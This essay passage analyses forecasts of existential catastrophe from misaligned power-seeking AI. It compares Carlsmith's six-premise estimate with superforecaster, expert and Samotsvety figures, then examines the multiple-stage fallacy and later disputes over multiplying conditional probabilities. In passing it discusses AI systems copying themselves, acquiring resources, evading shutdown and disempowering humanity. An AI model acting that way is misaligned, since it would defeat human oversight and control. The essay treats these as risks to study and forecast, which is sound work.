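In September 2022, 21 superforecasters read Carlsmith's report and gave their probabilities independently. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. It then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts.

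| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

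The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about whether people would build dangerous systems, but far less worried about what would happen afterwards. Their final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. These products are rough, because a group's medians needn't multiply to its overall median, but the contrast is very large. The biggest difference is on premise 5, where Carlsmith's credence is eight times theirs.

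The superforecasters' 40% on premise 6 is hard to interpret because few of them held a view near it. In the first round, eleven of the 21 gave the premise 75% or more and eight gave it 20% or less. The median was 20% among those classed as AI experts and 95% among the rest. The premise assumes that AI has already disempowered humanity for good, so whether it holds is partly a question of ethics. Thorstad notes that someone might deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic because adding happy people doesn't make the world better, because our descendants might suffer, or because our successors might be wiser than us. A good record of predicting elections doesn't qualify anyone to settle the ethical question. But replacing the 40% with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of the superforecasters' medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so disagreement about ethics explains little of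 the gap.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would make humanity extinct or drastically curtail its potential by 2200. That is six times their overall figure for Carlsmith's argument, but it is conditional on AGI and covers another 130 years. They gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. The two estimates can be consistent because the criteria for APS systems are easier to meet, but the gap is wide.

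### How far to defer to superforecasters

Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' 1%. He hadn't found the written arguments very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how much to trust the raw numbers on such distant questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. But he reasoned that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him somewhat less worried.

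The uncertain track record is his best reason. The unpersuasive written arguments are a weaker one because, as he acknowledged, good forecasters may do better by weighing considerations everyone already knows.

One reader who responded to Carlsmith had a harsher view of such exercises. This reader had taken part in a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and said that most of the superforecasters there hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth and that there was barely any arguing in the reader's own group. The tournament's median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

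In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project that allowed much more argument. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them work together for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

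The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, told Rodriguez and Harris in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought the groups' views together. The institute had picked people who strongly disagreed, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. Still, shallow engagement can't fully explain the low numbers.

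Timing explains more of the disagreement. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of AI doing severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm here included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction.

The sceptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, which would count against Carlsmith's argument whatever its premises. They responded more readily to demonstrations. Karger said they gave about a 1% chance that, by 2030, METR or a similar body would find leading models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a finding would raise their estimate of existential risk from 0.1% to 1%. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell short of that, but it was close enough that their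 2023 numbers may be out of date.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-range forecasts from the 2022 tournament after the questions had resolved. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress. This weakens the case for preferring superforecasters to experts on AI, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong about premise 5, because people could keep control even if AI advances faster than forecast.

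Estimates also vary between groups of forecasters. Lifland helped to found Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, most of whom had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report. In 2022 the group put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The figure was 14% among the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism, the movement in which much of the concern about AI risk developed. Both estimates are far above Good Judgment's 1%, and the extra 30 years can't plausibly explain the whole difference.

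### Newer forecasts

Superforecasters' views of AI have changed since 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2047. These answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, the same chance that Good Judgment's panel had given for 2070. The two groups consisted of different people and used different definitions, but the shift is large.

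The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ended in June. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. These figures can't replace the superforecasters' 1%, because the published summary gives them only for experts and because a catastrophe of that size need not be existential.

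Superforecasters were more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance, compared with the experts' 62%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Most forecasters had in mind events such as cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. This doesn't mean the superforecasters had changed their minds about premise 4, which requires ten times as much damage and requires that it come from misaligned power-seeking.

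### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these figures. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record. Insurers can use past car accidents, and astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics, but nobody has anything comparable for losing control of AI.

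They argue that a track record doesn't help either, because scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

That argument is strong against someone who simply announces a 1% chance of doom, but weaker against Carlsmith, whose six credences all lie between 40% and 95%. With enough similar questions, scoring can distinguish a forecaster who says 75% from one who says 15% fairly quickly. But there are hardly any such questions for premises 3 to 5, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the lack of similar past events still applies.

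They also argue from legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, they say, and shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, and asked whether policies shouldn't also help in that case.

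Karger replies that people who make decisions rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. Members of Congress who hold a hearing on AI risk already assume the risk is large enough to matter, and a published number lets others see that assumption and dispute it. He accepts that officials find it hard to act on a number from a black box and easier to act on an analyst's account of the mechanisms.

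Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of an AI accident that does $1 trillion of damage. On cost alone, the rule is worthwhile if that chance is above 2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower. For misaligned power-seeking that does this much damage by 2070, Carlsmith's first four premises give 13.5% and the superforecasters' medians give about 10%. Garfinkel's figure is 1.8%, slightly too low to justify the rule. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mainly about whether such a failure would go on to disempower humanity, which doesn't affect whether this rule is worth its cost.

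## Does multiplying conditional probabilities bias the answer?

The chain rule is exact, so if Carlsmith's six credences are right, the probability that all six premises are true is about 5%. A staged estimate can still go wrong, either because people pick bad numbers for the stages or because the event can happen without passing through them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, thinks these errors are common enough that people shouldn't reason this way at all. In a 2016 Facebook post, he named the habit the multiple-stage fallacy.

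Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. On Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, collecting enough delegates and winning the convention. Prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

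Trump's win proves little, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, since Silver was supposed to assume in his last two numbers that Trump had already passed the first four stages. That comparison is still a little unfair to Silver, because by then traders in the markets also knew how comfortably Trump was winning.

### Updating too little

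Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the spring of 2016 as he expected it to look, rather than a spring in which Trump had been beating everyone for months. Knowing to condition on the earlier steps doesn't fully solve this, because people update less on a surprise they imagine than on one they live through.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that voters are much angrier with their party than pollsters think. Trump has a 90% chance of passing each of three stages if they are and a 10% chance if they aren't. Before anything happens, each stage looks like 50%, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The correct figure is almost three times higher:

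P(all three) = 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

Passing the first stage makes it 90% likely that the voters are angry, which raises the chance of passing the second to 82%. Passing both raises the chance of passing the third to 89%. A forecaster who updates, but only to 65% and 70%, gets an overall probability of 23%, which is still much too low.

In Carlsmith's argument, the hidden fact might be that AI systems' goals are much harder to control than he thinks, or that governments are worse at responding to accidents. Either would raise the probabilities of several later premises at once. Carlsmith lists this bias among his worries and partly adjusted for it. When he reworked the argument without the premise about incentives, he lowered his credence that alignment is harder from 40% to 35%, because developers with less reason to build these systems would be harder to tempt.

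Conditioning can also lower a credence. A trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting, so if premise 4 is true, premise 5 is in one respect less likely. A forecaster who ignored this would overestimate the risk.

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had split the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) works into about 30 parts. Kaufman replied that his numbers were already conditional. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter defended Yudkowsky with a good point about Kaufman's figures, which gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, it might be because cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Checking for effects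 like that is hard with 30 numbers and more manageable with six. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

### Avoiding extreme credences

People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence. Six stages at 90% each multiply to 53%, and six at 95% multiply to 74%. Soares's overall figure was above 77%, which would require about 96% for each of six equally likely stages. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic can always list more stages.

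But the same reluctance to give extreme probabilities can raise an estimate a great deal if one premise is nearly impossible. Someone who thinks a premise has a 1% chance, but writes 5% to avoid sounding arrogant, makes the total five times too high. Writing 90% instead of 98% for a nearly certain premise makes the total only 8% too low. Anyone who thinks disempowering humanity is close to impossible therefore has more reason to worry about overestimating the risk than underestimating it.

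### Routes the stages leave out

The product covers only catastrophes in which every premise is true, so if the credences are right, it is a lower bound on the total risk. It omits cases where, for example, somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or a system seeks power without meeting Carlsmith's definition of APS. Carlsmith accepts this, but still thinks the premises capture most of what he is unsure about, and says he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if he learned that one was false. In a later discussion he doubted that the omitted routes made up more than about half the risk. If they made up exactly half, his 5% would become 10%.

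Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every route to disaster, because different factors matter on different routes. For example, a badly run organisation can cause a disaster with a system that has little autonomy. They argue that we can infer little about the overall risk from blocking one route until we have examined the others. This objection applies less to Carlsmith's estimate than to most, because he was only trying to cover misaligned power-seeking.

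Soares and Lifland have a more basic objection to the list of premises. They think survival, rather than catastrophe, may be the outcome that requires many things to happen. For example, researchers might have to solve alignment, every leading developer might have to use the solution, and governments might have to stop reckless developers. If survival requires six such things and each has an 80% chance, the chance of getting all six is about 26%.

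Lifland compares this to a board game, where good players think about which positions would nearly guarantee a win. For AI, that would be a world in which nobody will deploy a system that takes over. This is why he worries so much about the number of developers. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a takeover, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

Carlsmith agreed that his report could have said more about the need to reach such a world. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too much else, including misuse and every other existential risk.

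The two ways to frame the problem are compatible, because a single premise can cover many possible failures. Premise 5 is true if governments don't notice the danger in time, or notice and can't agree, or agree and can't enforce anything. Soares and Lifland have therefore given a reason to raise some of Carlsmith's credences, but not to reject multiplying them. Their own conjunction also has the weakness that Yudkowsky found in Silver's. A civilisation careful enough to solve alignment is probably more likely to regulate AI well, so the chance of getting all six things right should be higher than 26%.

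### Carlsmith's checks

Carlsmith replies that using few premises is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to happen. Someone asked directly about an AI takeover may picture one vivid story and forget that each part of it could fail. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and some events do have many requirements.

To test whether the number of premises was driving his answer, he rewrote the argument with three:

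- It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%
- Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy: 35%
- Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans badly enough to cause an existential catastrophe: 20%

These multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the original 5.1%. If extra premises had been lowering his answer, the shorter version should have given a higher figure.

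He also wrote positive versions, which ask for the chance that things go well at each step. The three-step version gives a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems. If someone can, there is a 65% chance that alignment isn't much harder, and if it is much harder, an 80% chance that no catastrophe follows. The total chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 95%. But each of the three inputs is 100% minus the earlier one, so the two versions had to give the same answer.

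Carlsmith concedes that this does little to remove the biases, partly because he had got used to thinking in six premises before he wrote the alternatives. A better test would give the three-premise version to one group of readers and the six-premise version to another.

Carlsmith also had two reasons to lower his estimate. The whole scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and predictions of that type are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were also already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both in his credences, so anyone who raises his 5% to correct for the multiple-stage fallacy is adjusting a figure he had already lowered for other reasons.

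### Direct estimates against multiplied ones

If splitting an event into stages makes people's answers too low, their direct estimates should tend to be higher than the products of their credences for the stages. The final forecasts from Good Judgment's superforecasters seem to fit this, but their first-round forecasts don't. Their final medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, and their final median for the whole argument was 1%. Their first-round medians multiply to 0.9%, three times the 0.3% they gave for the whole argument in that round.

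Neither gap is good evidence, because the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the products. For example, three forecasters might give two premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, 20% and 20%, and 10% and 90%. Their products are 9%, 4% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The median for each premise is 20%, and those medians multiply to 4%, even though no forecaster has made a mistake.

Individual reviewers' estimates are more informative, but most reviewers gave an overall figure that matches the product of their probabilities. Three gave higher figures. Kokotajlo gave 65% against a product of 44%, and Garfinkel gave a couple of percent against 0.4%. Lifland's probabilities multiply to 30%, and he gave 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, though that also covers catastrophes outside Carlsmith's subject.

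All three gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but a gap doesn't show which number is wrong. If Kokotajlo's 65% includes catastrophes in which some premise is false, those have to account for the missing 21 percentage points. His credences leave a 33% chance that APS systems become possible but a later premise fails, so almost two thirds of those cases would have to end in catastrophe, which seems too many. More likely, either some of his six credences were lower than he really believed or his 65% was too high.

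### Pooling many people's credences

To look for signs of bad conditioning in the reviewers' credences, a 2023 analysis calculated the correlation between each pair of premises across the reviewers. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a high credence tended to give the others high credences too. If each correlation were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of so few negative ones would be 0.4%. They aren't independent, though, and the analyst advised readers to put almost no trust in the result. The sample was also very small, and Soares had a large influence on the result. He had grouped his premises, and the analysis split his grouped figures evenly, which gave him 97% or 98% on five premises.

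Even a reliable correlation across people wouldn't show that any one of them had conditioned badly. In the Trump example, a person who is sure the voters are angry gives every stage 90%, and one who is sure they aren't gives every stage 10%. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but neither has conditioned badly, because both are already sure and have nothing to update. A third person would make a mistake by averaging their answers stage by stage, getting 50% each time and multiplying to 12.5%. Averaging their totals, 72.9% and 0.1%, gives the correct 36.5%.

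An essay written for a 2022 contest on AI forecasts pooled people's answers in much the same way. The essayist argued that people overestimate the risk because they multiply single best guesses and ignore how uncertain those guesses are. The essayist surveyed 42 people on questions based on Carlsmith's premises, without the 2070 deadline. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The central result was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% when the essayist ignored the spread of answers. Just over half the runs came out below 3%, and about one in 20 at 50% or more.

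When probabilities are multiplied, a low one pulls the total down sharply, and high ones can't offset it because none can exceed 100%. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth stage at 100% leaves that total unchanged. The essayist took this as a reason to think the real risk is probably low.

One critic objected that a survey of many people will always include some who don't condition properly or who give answers near 50% to avoid sounding overconfident. In a model where every premise must be true, their answers lower the final estimate. The critic expected the same survey to give a much higher but equally misleading figure if it were built around a model with many separate routes to catastrophe.

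Mixing answers from different people makes this worse. Suppose one respondent in ten is a sceptic who gives every premise 1%. Only a tenth of respondents then believe the total probability is tiny, but when the simulation draws six answers separately, 47% of runs include at least one sceptic's answer of 1%.

The 1.6% also depends on an unusual average, the geometric mean of the odds. If half the runs gave 0.1% and half gave 20%, that average would be 1.6%. But someone who thought the two figures equally likely to be right should put the risk at 10%, the ordinary average. The essay's method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord about why nobody has found alien civilisations. In that paper the spread matters a great deal, because an average of five billion civilisations is compatible with a 50% chance of none. The essay's runs are already probabilities, so the overall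 estimate should be their ordinary average, which the essay acknowledges is much higher than 1.6%.

### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%

The same argument recurred over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim in the title. In the review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at only 2.6%. He listed five things that could prevent this and estimated the chance of each, given that the earlier ones had failed.

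| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026) that the estimate suffers from all three parts of the fallacy. He objected especially to the blogger's remark that "the outside view on each step", a view based on general experience rather than the details of the case, leaves considerable uncertainty. Harms imagines someone who splits the next century into years and thinks a 99% chance of surviving AI sounds reasonable for each, which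 results in a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. In a similar example from the blogger's own post, someone who finds the details too hard gives each of the five steps 50% and gets 3.1%. Three steps would have given 12.5%, so the answer depends mostly on the number of steps.

Harms also accuses the blogger of counting evidence twice, because some of his reasons for optimism about better alignment methods, such as shaping an AI's drives by reinforcement learning, are forms of the ordinary training that that row assumes has already failed. The omitted routes Harms mentions are a single rogue AI in a world where most are aligned, people gradually losing their influence to AI without any takeover, and misuse, which the blogger had estimated separately at about 8%.

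Harms then breaks the row about shutting the AI down into five steps. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, well below the blogger's 60%. Putting 33% into the table raises the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. In the comments under *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reader replied that if catastrophe needs many things to happen, preventing any one of them avoids it. That is correct, but preventing one of them may itself require five things to happen.

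The blogger had anticipated the charge in a footnote to his post. He agreed that people can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages, but added that they also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. He said he had explicitly assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. He thought Silver's case was different because a Trump who had passed three stages was very likely to pass the rest, while a misaligned AI might still fail to kill everyone.

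This is a fair defence of the last row, since whether an AI could defeat humanity is largely a separate question from whether its makers aligned it. It is less convincing for the two rows at 70%. If ordinary training had failed, that would suggest alignment is harder than the blogger thinks, so he should be less confident in whatever researchers try next. Lowering the second 70% to 40%, and the 60% for a shutdown to 40% as well, would triple his total to 7.8%. That is still far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Their claim assumes that somebody builds the AI, which removes the first row. A reader who gave the other four rows equal chances would have to put each below 3% to reach even 90%.
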